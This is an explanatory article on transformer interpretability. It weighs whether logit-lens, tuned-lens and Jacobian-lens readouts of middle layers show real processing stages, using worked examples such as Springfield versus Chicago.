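# Do a language model's layers pass through stages on the way to a verdict?

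## What a language model does between the question and the verdict

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes the text through dozens of layers, one after another. The verdict, meaning the answer a model gives when it must choose, appears only after the last layer. It may be a fact, an option letter, a moral judgment or the preferred one of two responses. Where a model's internal numbers are open to inspection, researchers can stop at any layer and estimate which answer is ahead. Sometimes an obvious but wrong answer leads halfway through and loses by the end, which some researchers have interpreted as a quick guess followed by something like reflection. But the same pattern would appear if a running total of the layers'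 contributions merely happened to change sign late, so the pattern alone is not enough to support that interpretation.

### One forward pass

The answer to "What is the capital of Illinois?" is Springfield, but Chicago is far larger and better known. For that reason, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) used this pair of cities as a test item in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*.

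A model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Meta model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for looking inside such models. Next, a model replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, vectors of 1,600 numbers each and 48 layers.

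From here on, the model keeps one vector per token position, and each layer changes it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. Its depth is how far through the stack of layers it lies, as a fraction from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

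Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. The attention block consists of several heads. Each head gives a weight to the current position and to every earlier one, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the hidden states at those positions by a learned matrix, sums the results in proportion to the weights and adds the sum to the current position's stream. The last position of the question, where the answer has to start, can therefore pick up information from "capital" and "Illinois". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of the feed-forward block as a memory, in which one learned matrix detects patterns in the hidden state and a second adds a stored vector to the stream for each pattern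 found.

The whole pass fits into two lines, here in slightly simplified notation from *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026):

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{attention}_\ell + \mathrm{feedforward}_\ell$$

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

The first line describes layer ℓ, which takes the hidden state from the layer below and adds two vectors to it. The second line applies once, after the last layer L. LN rescales the vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns it into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive and sum to one. One run through these steps is a forward pass, and it produces one token. Easy and hard questions go through the same layers in the same order.

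The log-odds, the log probability of one answer minus that of the other, is the most convenient measure for a choice between two answers. Suppose the model's final probabilities are 0.61 for Springfield and 0.05 for Chicago. The ratio is 12.2 and its natural logarithm is 2.5, which is positive because Springfield leads. Softmax exponentiates each answer's score and divides by the same total, which cancels in the ratio, so the log-odds equals Springfield's score minus Chicago's. Where a name takes several tokens, Hu and colleagues compare the first token of each name.

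The final hidden state is a sum of everything the layers have added, and the unembedding is linear. Ferrando and colleagues show that each attention head and feed-forward block therefore makes a separate contribution to every score, if the final rescaling is held fixed. Some contributions favour Springfield and others favour Chicago, and the log-odds is their net effect.

A researcher can also apply the final readout early, to a middle layer. For a model with 40 layers the result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

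| Layer | Depth | Log-odds, Springfield minus Chicago | As odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.0 | even |
| 10 | 0.25 | −0.7 | 2 to 1 for Chicago |
| 20 | 0.50 | −1.6 | 5 to 1 for Chicago |
| 28 | 0.70 | +0.7 | 2 to 1 for Springfield |
| 34 | 0.85 | +1.9 | 7 to 1 for Springfield |
| 40 | 1.00 | +2.5 | 12 to 1 for Springfield |

The model computes only the last row when it answers. Each row above it shows what the output would be if the remaining layers were skipped and the unembedding were applied straight after that row's layer.

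### Depth inside a pass and reasoning in writing

To write more than one token, the model appends each new token to the text and runs again. Many current models use this to reason in writing, producing a long chain of thought, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. This adds a different kind of depth from the one in the table. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that information in a standard transformer moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but can get from a late layer back to an early one only through a written token. A model that has to answer at once goes through its layers only once, while a model that first writes "Chicago is the largest city, but not the capital" can feed that sentence to its first layer on the next pass.

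A model can do some computation in a single pass through its layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum text length, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model they examined and 11,662 for the largest. It doesn't show how many of those steps a trained model uses. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, tested 14 models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before their answers. GPT-5.5, the newest of the 14, succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes, and that task length has doubled roughly every year since 2019. Some of the tasks need answers many tokens long, so the result covers more than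 single passes. Ward and colleagues also attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning.

The dispute is about whether a model's layers go through stages within one forward pass, which produces a single token. This is much harder to tell than whether a written argument has steps, since anyone can read those in order.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea goes back to *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. The post applied GPT-2's unembedding to the model's middle layers, a method it named the logit lens, and found that the output made sense. Very early layers often gave nonsense. The layers after them gave "shallow guesses", words of the right part of speech or register. The guesses then improved until, somewhere in the middle, the output was a "pretty good guess" at the next token, which later layers refined. In one example,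 the text broke off after "an aut" in a sentence about GPT-3. A middle layer continued it with "oreceptor", and later layers replaced this with the correct "oregressive".

The post acknowledged that some of the phases were sometimes missing and that the lens showed only part of what the hidden states held. One of its examples fits poorly with the idea that easy predictions come early. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to the last word. Copying "plasma" is easy, yet it became the top prediction only in the very last layers.

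Four years later Hu and Franke put the idea in psychological terms in *Deep and shallow thinking in a single forward pass*, a workshop paper on questions with a tempting wrong answer. They reported "suggestive evidence" that early layers favor the intuitive answer even when the final answer is correct. The lay summary of *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, a 2026 conference paper, similarly compares the layers to the floors of a building, where the model decides easy words on the ground floor and revises difficult ones much further up.

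### Four things "stage" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "stage." If the invented table were real, someone who said that the model passed through a Chicago stage and then a Springfield stage could be making any of four very different claims.

A *descriptive stage* is a stretch of layers over which a measured curve behaves in the same way. Here the log-odds is negative from about depth 0.25 to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and positive afterwards. We can call these stretches stages if we accept the curve and the method used to produce it, without claiming anything about how the layers work. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) describes stages of this kind, in which early guesses follow the statistics of the training text and later layers revise many of them. Descriptive stages are easy to find, perhaps too easy, because any curve that ends at a different value from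 where it started can be divided somewhere.

A *functional stage* is a stretch of layers that does a different job from the layers around it. For example, the layers up to depth 0.5 might collect the cities of Illinois, and the later layers might pick out the capital. That is a much stronger claim than the table supports. One prediction is that damaging the later layers should impair answers to "What is the capital of Illinois?" more than answers to "Name a city in Illinois". The same curve could arise if every layer did the same mix of work and the pushes towards Chicago happened to come from lower layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* claims that layers have different functions on multiple-choice questions, with early layers bringing the valid option letters to the top of the ranking and later layers choosing among them.

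A *serial stage* is a stretch whose result a later stretch needs and uses. On this reading the later layers take the lead of Chicago as an input, and arrive at Springfield by working on it. If someone could erase that lead at depth 0.5 and the later layers still added exactly the same amounts for Springfield, there was no correction of a guess, only two contributions that entered the sum at different heights. Simple algebra shows why this is a real possibility. Ferrando and colleagues consider a toy transformer with two layers that each multiply their input by a matrix, A₁ and A₂, and add the product to the stream. Written out, the scores for an input x are

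$$xW_U + xA_1W_U + xA_2W_U + xA_1A_2W_U$$

Only the last term runs through both layers in turn. In the third, layer 2 works directly on the input, without using layer 1's output. A real model has far more such paths, and its architecture doesn't determine how much the long ones contribute to a verdict. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that the long paths dominate. Many later layers seem to work independently of one another and only refine the final probabilities, and harder problems do not shift the computation to deeper layers. Functional stages also don't have to be serial. One stretch of layers could recall the cities of Illinois while another suppresses cities that are not capitals, both working directly from the question.

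A *psychological stage* is a stretch of layers said to perform a kind of human thinking. Chicago's lead is then an intuition, and the turn to Springfield is a deliberation. These labels borrow from the theory that people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking and a slow, deliberate one. Using them commits us to saying that the model has whatever makes those words apt for people. Hu, Lepori and Franke speak of "two-stage processing", but they are more cautious than the term might suggest. They compare summary measures of whole passes with human response times and errors, and they expressly do not match particular layers to particular moments in human thought. *From Latent Signals to Reflection Behavior* (2026) moves more freely between functional and psychological labels. It calls one set of activations "latent-control", which sounds like a function, and describes prompts as moving it in a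 "deep or quick-thinking direction", which sounds like psychology.

### Decodable, influential, used

Claims about what happens at a given depth need evidence from inside the model, and most of it comes from four tools. A lens turns a middle layer's hidden state into a ranking of output tokens. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the correct answer, from hidden states. Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the output changes. Ablation removes a direction, a component or a whole layer to see how the output changes without it.

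Lincroft and colleagues demonstrate patching with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". They ran the model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, took the layer-20 hidden state at the word "Tower", and copied it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The answer changed to "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for that same hidden state, so the lens's top-ranked word need not match the answer a state produces when patched in.

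Results from these tools support claims of different strengths. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, distinguishes three. Information is *decodable* if someone can read it from a hidden state. A state is *influential* if changing it changes the verdict. Information is *used* if the model relied on it to reach its verdict. In the Illinois case, a probe might find "Springfield" at depth 0.5 while the lens still shows Chicago, which would make the right answer decodable there. Copying in the state from a question about Ohio might change the answer to Columbus, which would make the state influential. Neither result would show that the model used the information the probe found to reach Springfield. Mukherjee and Sitaram say they establish the first two claims for their judges but not the third.

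Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers in the late 2010s, working mainly with probes, catalogued much of what hidden states contain. But a hidden state can contain a good deal of information that no later layer uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows this in transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' positions, but patching those positions no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. So saying that a hidden state influences the verdict is a stronger claim than saying that a probe can decode information from it, but the first doesn't imply the second, at least for the probe being used.

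It is even harder to show that a model uses a component, and not only that the component can influence the output, because the rest of the network reacts when one part is disturbed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on an example from neuroscience. When researchers briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disrupted other regions downstream, so its effect didn't measure what the silenced region itself contributes to singing. Language models also compensate for damage, within a single pass. When an attention head is removed, later components partly make up for it, by an amount that varies with the input.

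Their remedy is to say beforehand what operation a component is supposed to perform, and then predict what an intervention should and should not change. In the Illinois example, someone who thinks the later layers correct a guess of Chicago would have to predict what those layers add when the guess is absent or is some other city.

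## How an unfinished prediction is read from a middle layer

The invented Illinois table shows the final readout applied directly to the middle layers. Other methods can rank different tokens first for the same hidden state. Researchers mostly use the logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens. All three end with the model's own normalisation and unembedding, but differ in what they do to the hidden state before that.

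### The logit lens and its coordinates

The logit lens does nothing to it beforehand:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell))$$

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that applying the unembedding directly to a layer's output treats everything the later layers would add as zero. This is exact after the last layer, where nothing is left to add. At a middle layer, the result makes sense only if the model already stores each answer in the direction the unembedding uses to score it.

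*interpreting GPT*, the post that introduced the method, warned that it could fail. A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer. It would lose no information, but the unembedding would turn its middle layers into nonsense. The post gave two reasons why trained models mostly avoid this. Each layer adds to its input, so leaving the coordinates alone is the easiest thing to learn, and training usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. These reasons suggest that any drift in the coordinates across layers will be slow, but they don't rule it out.

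A two-dimensional example shows how much damage a change of coordinates can do. Suppose each hidden state has just two numbers and the model answers "yes" or "no". The unembedding reads "yes" along (1, 0) and "no" along (0, 1), so the log-odds is the first number minus the second. (The normalisation doesn't change which answer leads, so we can ignore it.) The middle layers, however, store "yes" along (0, 1) and "no" along (1, 0), and a later layer swaps the two axes. On some question the model has firmly settled on "yes" by the middle layer:

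| | Hidden state | Log-odds from the logit lens | Log-odds with the right map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (0.5, 2.0) | −1.5, or 4.5 to 1 for "no" | +1.5, or 4.5 to 1 for "yes" |
| After the swap | (2.0, 0.5) | +1.5, or 4.5 to 1 for "yes" | +1.5, or 4.5 to 1 for "yes" |

The logit lens reports a change of mind that never happened. The right map for the middle layer is the matrix that swaps the two numbers:

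$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 2.0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.0 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

After the swap, the state needs no further map, and the reversal disappears. A question whose answer is "no" would show the opposite reversal, from an early "yes" to "no". So a researcher who looked at both kinds of question would see a reversal in every one, which should arouse suspicion.

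The numbers would be identical, and the same matrix would fit them, if the middle layer really did lean towards the wrong answer on every question and the later layer negated it. No readout can distinguish a change of coordinates from a systematic change of verdict, because the difference lies in how the other layers treat the state. Testing how they treat it requires intervening on the model.

### The tuned lens

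Belrose and colleagues proposed to learn the map from data. For each layer they train a matrix A and a vector b, which together form an affine map, and apply it before the usual readout:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution:

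$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\mathrm{final}} \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{lens},\ell}\right)\right]$$

KL divergence is zero when two distributions match, and large when the lens gives low probability to tokens that the model gives high probability. The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct. In the two-dimensional example, training would give A = P and b = 0.

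Real models need a correction of this kind. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues got no interpretable predictions from the logit lens before layer 21. On BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had last read. They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the averages of the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the final outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and its 12-billion-parameter relative differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

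If the logit lens underrates a word at layer 10 on average, we can predict without seeing the text that the word's probability will rise in later layers. A rational agent's beliefs don't move in a direction known in advance. Belrose and colleagues therefore conclude that the logit lens's readouts can't be interpreted as beliefs changing from layer to layer in response to new evidence.

The choice of lens can reverse a result. The settling depth is the depth after which the answer a lens favours stops changing. Belrose and colleagues use a version of it that counts layers until the top token stops changing. They tested whether the questions that settle in later layers are also the ones the model settled later in training. For Pythia 12B, the correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks with the tuned lens, but negative on two of them with the logit lens. On QQP, which asks whether two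 questions mean the same thing, it was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output from a hidden state, so it can learn to use clues about work that later layers have yet to do. In one test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, the model had to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from depth 0.38 onwards, while the logit lens showed "Mars" before "red" in the upper layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes the test, suggests that the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, "red" at depth 0.38 may mean little more than "a colour", and a settling depth computed from this curve would be too early.

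Where the state gives the lens little to go on, it falls back on frequent tokens. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the learned matrix A does almost nothing and the lens's whole advantage over the logit lens comes from b, which is the same for every input. We can work out what that does to a choice between two answers. Write u for the row of the unembedding that belongs to each city and leave out the normalisation again. If A is the identity, then

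$$\text{log-odds} = (u_{\mathrm{Springfield}} - u_{\mathrm{Chicago}}) \cdot h_\ell + (u_{\mathrm{Springfield}} - u_{\mathrm{Chicago}}) \cdot b_\ell$$

The first term is what the logit lens would show, and the second is a constant. If b favours common names, it raises Chicago's log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt, even in a sentence about football. On a plot this looks exactly like an early intuitive guess. A simple check is to measure the log-odds for the same two cities on unrelated prompts and subtract that baseline.

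*Darkness Visible* (2026) gives a rough measure of how much a trained map can contribute by itself. Before any layer of a 12-layer model had run, the tuned lens picked the correct next token 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the logit lens. At that point the hidden state represents little more than the current token, so the extra correct predictions must come from what the map has learned about which tokens tend to follow which. The tuned lens led by 6 to 8 percentage points through most of the layers, and both lenses scored 39% at the last one.

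The tuned lens reads information that can influence the model's verdict. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the hidden state that their lens depends on most, then erased those directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effect on the lens and the effect on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. But we can't tell from the lens whether the model has already worked out the answer at that layer or whether the hidden state just contains enough information to predict it.

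### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also puts a matrix in front of the readout, but nobody trains that matrix to predict anything. Take the hidden state at one position t and nudge one of its numbers slightly. The final hidden states at that position and at all later positions t′ shift in response. The table of all these slopes, one for each pair of input number and output number, is a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which gives one matrix per layer:

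$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \mathrm{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If J is the identity matrix, this method is the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, the final state is always P times the middle state, so every slope is an entry of P. The average is therefore also P, and this method too removes the false change in the prediction.

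Averaging works less well when the later layers treat different inputs differently. Suppose they swap the axes on 70% of inputs and leave them unchanged on the other 30%. The average is then 0.7P + 0.3I, which turns the middle state (0.5, 2.0) into (1.55, 0.95), a lead of 0.6 for "yes". This gives the right answer for the swapped inputs, although their lead should be 1.5, and the wrong answer for the rest.

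Barez and colleagues describe the logit and tuned lenses as estimates of which token probably comes next, and the Jacobian lens as an account of how a state influences what the model outputs. The top word in a Jacobian readout may be one that the model uses in its intermediate computation but won't write. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, compares the Jacobian and logit lenses on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" from layer 21, then words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens shows "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. It would be odd to treat "spiders" at layer 22 as a verdict that the model later revised.

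*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, offers an intuition for why slopes behave differently from a trained fit. A regression predicts what the model will probably represent at the end, given that it represents basketball now, so it picks up everything that usually goes along with basketball. A slope measures only the effect of adding a tiny bit more "basketball", which is too little to set off further processing.

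I think that is roughly right as a picture, but the mathematics is less clear-cut.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) analyses the Jacobian lens as a linear fit to the average of the final states at the current and later positions. By Stein's lemma, a function's average slope equals its best-fitting regression slope when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Averaging slopes and fitting a regression would therefore give the same matrix if hidden states were Gaussian and nothing else affected the output. But hidden states are not Gaussian, and the final state also depends on hidden states at other positions, which a Jacobian holds fixed while a regression lets them vary.

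The readouts also have known faults. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept that takes several tokens shows up in fragments, such as "phot" for "photosynthesis". Gurnee and colleagues also found top-ranked tokens they couldn't interpret, and they don't know whether these are noise or content they failed to recognise. According to the commissioned review, the lens is likely to miss some concepts and produce false positives. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, prove that the averaged slopes also depend on how the network would respond to states it never reaches.

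### How the lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to compute a known one-token concept that appeared in neither the text nor the answer, and they scored each lens by how high it ranked that concept. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step facts and word associations, and substantial on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and typos. The tuned lens scored lowest. It recovered almost nothing on poetry and word associations because it is trained to predict the next token, which in those two sets was only a line break or a full stop.

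They then tested whether the lenses' directions affect the model's output. On the two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the hidden concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. But when they scored the lenses on matching the model's actual next-token distribution, the tuned lens was best at every depth and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. The best lens therefore depends on what it is used for, and matching the next-token distribution may well matter more for a study of verdicts.

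The agreement between lenses in Sonnet 4.5 changes with depth:

| Depth | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | No two lenses agree on the top token |
| 0.38 to 0.58 | The Jacobian lens begins to show intermediate concepts; the logit lens mostly does not |
| 0.62 to 0.92 | The logit lens moves towards the Jacobian lens; the tuned lens still shows the eventual output |
| Last few layers | All three show the next token |

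According to the commissioned review, however, the Jacobian lens scored only mildly better than the logit lens when Anthropic restricted it to its effect on the current position. Most of its measured advantage comes from counting effects on later positions. A verdict usually depends on the very next token, so these scores give little reason to think that the Jacobian lens is much better at identifying which verdict the model currently favours.

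Attempts to repeat the results on other models have had mixed success. The reviewer and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts and reproduced the multilingual and typo results. Scores on associations were low, though relevant words still ranked well above others. They failed to reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, which the reviewer thinks may be due to their own errors or to a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept's direction changed answers, but swapping the answer's own direction worked better. The reviewer suspects that the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that lie close together in the model's representation.

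On GPT-2 small and medium, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens. Across 60 prompts, it ranked the model's own top token lower at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 barely changed the small model's result. The low rankings fit Anthropic's finding that the lens is poor at matching the next token. But it also did worse on the five tokens after that, which is harder to explain because later tokens are supposed to be its strength. These models are tiny by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the results may not carry over to larger models.

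The GPT-2 tests also showed that a lens can get a good average rank by ranking common tokens highly whatever the input. Setting all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero made the Jacobian lens beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across the 60 prompts, all filler such as commas.

Among larger models, the benefit of the Jacobian lens seems to depend on the model family. *Silent Dissent* (2026) traced an unspoken intermediate fact in models that were under pressure to agree with others. In two Qwen models, the fact showed up in the Jacobian lens many layers before it did in the logit lens. In a Gemma model, it showed up in both lenses together, close to the output. The result for a Llama model fell in between.

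### What the first third of the layers can tell us

Gurnee and colleagues found Jacobian readouts noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. They suggest that the early layers may not yet hold anything the model could put into words, or may hold such content in a form the lens can't read. There is some evidence for the second explanation. At these depths, the lens's directions for different tokens crowd into a small part of the available space, which makes the tokens hard to tell apart.

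Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that doesn't rely on the lens. They blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers the hidden state followed the proportions smoothly, but from about depth 0.38 it snapped to one country or the other. This suggests a real and important change in the model around that depth, though it doesn't show that the earlier layers contain no preference between two answers.

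This seriously limits claims about early intuitions. The first two rows of the Illinois table fall in this range. If the model behaved like Sonnet 4.5, Chicago's two-to-one lead at layer 10 would come from a region where the lenses give conflicting readings and the tuned lens adds much the same constant to every question. A researcher needs evidence from another method to claim either that the early layers contain a shallow guess or that they contain no guess at all. The boundary may not lie at one third in every model, so it has to be checked in each one.

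### When two lenses agree

Since the lenses fail in different ways, agreement between them can rule out some explanations. Suppose the logit lens and the tuned lens both put Chicago ahead at depth 0.5 and Springfield ahead at 0.7. If Chicago's early lead came from a coordinate mismatch that training can correct, it would probably have disappeared under the tuned lens. A lens that skips ahead to the output doesn't explain the lead either, because it would show Springfield too soon. The remaining explanation is that the lenses favor common names, which the unrelated prompts can test. If that doesn't account for the lead, there is a good case for a descriptive stage.

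Some studies have already done part of this check. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts from a set of yes-or-no questions and found little difference in its results, although it trained the lens only once per model. Agreement between two trained lenses is weaker evidence, because both may predict the model's final output in the same way. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) found that trained lenses agreed with one another at every size from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters, while the logit lens agreed with them less as models grew. Agreement in the last few layers is not evidence, because all the lenses have to converge there.

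It is much safer to claim that the answer settles in the second half of the layers than that it settles at layer 23. When *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* retrained its lenses on an 8-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, the coarse results held but the exact layer it selected changed. Prediction depth was also among the last measurements to stabilise during training.

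Even perfect agreement shows only what can be read from a state through the unembedding, not that any later layer uses the same information. The scores for two answers also capture very little of what a hidden state contains. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models that process both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture. Simple probes could recover almost everything about the scene from the hidden states, including the colours of objects not mentioned in the question. The final scores for "Yes" and "No" mainly reflected things that could alter the answer, such as noise in the image. A log-odds curve can therefore stay flat across layers where the model is doing a lot of computation.

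## How predictions change with depth on ordinary tasks

Through a tuned lens, the first layers of a language model seem to predict very common words, such as "the" and "of", almost regardless of the text. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues use this observation as the basis for a general account of how models use their layers, which they call "Guess-then-Refine". They attribute the early guesses to a lack of context and say that context builds up in later layers. They tested GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, the newest of which dates from 2024.

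### Common words in the early layers

They cut off Wikipedia paragraphs at random points, had each model predict the next token, and recorded the lens's top token after every layer. They also sorted each model's vocabulary by how often the tokens occur in Wikipedia, where the ten most common make up about a quarter of the text. In Pythia-6.9B, these ten tokens made up more than 75% of the lens's top tokens after the first layer, but only about a third after the last. Tokens outside the thousand most common made up about 10% of the top tokens early on and several times that share by the end.

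Later layers overturned almost 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most common tokens, and nearly all of those that were rarer tokens. Gupta and colleagues treat this "decision flip rate" as a measure of refinement, which is a strong interpretation. If the state after the first layer holds little information about the next token, any readout of it will mostly disagree with the final answer, whether or not the later layers refined an early guess.

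### Does the guess belong to the model or to the lens?

The tuned lens could produce this pattern even if the model made no guess at all. Suppose a hidden state contains no information about the text. The lens must then output the same distribution q every time, and its training picks the q with the lowest average divergence from the model's final distribution p:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)\right] - \sum_v \bar{p}(v)\log q(v)$$

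Here v runs over the vocabulary and p̄ is the model's final distribution averaged over all texts. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the rest is smallest when q equals p̄. A lens whose input carries no information about the text therefore outputs the model's average prediction, with a very common token at the top.

Gupta and colleagues use much the same reasoning to explain why the model would guess common words. Without information about the text, a common token is the best guess, and they think pre-training teaches the model to make it. But pre-training scores only the last layer's output, while training the lens directly rewards a good guess after layer 1.

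They ran two checks for this kind of bias. In the first, they averaged the probability of each token over many texts, and found that the tuned lens's averages in the early layers matched those of the final output. They concluded that the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability. That is true, but a lens with no information would pass the same check. Take an invented model that is always certain, and that predicts "the" on 40% of texts, "river" on 30% and "ran" on 30%. An uninformed lens outputs 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on every text:

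| | Model's final output | Lens with no information |
|---|---|---|
| "the" is the top token | on 40% of texts | on 100% of texts |
| Average probability of "the" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The averages match perfectly, while the share of top places more than doubles. The match was expected, because Belrose and colleagues had already shown that the tuned lens's averages are far less biased than the logit lens's.

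The second check is better. Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after cutting the influence of "the" on the training loss by a factor of 1,000. In Pythia-6.9B, "the" was still the second most frequent top token in the early layers. If the cut applied wherever "the" had any probability in the target distribution, a lens relying on its constant term should have almost stopped predicting it, so something in the early states must raise the word's probability. If the cut applied only where "the" was the correct prediction, the lens could still have learned from all the other texts to give it a fairly high probability. Either way, the check covers one token in one model, and the other nine common tokens kept their full weight.

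They also argue that an artefact of the training loss would appear at every layer, since the lens is trained with the same loss at each one, but common tokens dominate only in early layers. This rules out a lens that predicts common tokens whatever the state contains. The lens could still be predicting them only when the state is uninformative, which would also make them dominate only early on, because later states are informative.

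The logit lens, which has no training of its own, instead shows rare tokens as most of the top predictions in early layers. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's known failure in those layers. They are probably right, since the rare group contains tens of thousands of tokens and a near-random readout would usually pick one of them. But then the evidence for early guesses comes from only one kind of lens. A simple test would be to give the tuned lens the average hidden state of an early layer, which doesn't come from any particular text. If "the" still ranked first, that would suggest the guess comes from the lens rather than the model.

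The evidence supports only the more modest finding that early states hold little information about the next token and later ones hold more. To show that the model itself starts from a guess, researchers would have to find the guess in the state and show that later layers respond to it.

### Function words and facts

Gupta and colleagues also propose that easy predictions need fewer layers. They used the tuned lens to find the first layer at which the model's final choice of token ranked first. On average, in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first ranked top at around layer 5, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so at nearly layer 20.

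This comparison has the same problem. If the lens puts "the" first on most texts, it will be right early whenever the final answer is "the". Gupta and colleagues found similar results when they measured the last time a token reached the top. They also showed that at layer 10, the lens's top token was almost twice as likely to match the final one for function words and punctuation as for content words. Both checks use the same lens, so both are biased toward common words in the same way.

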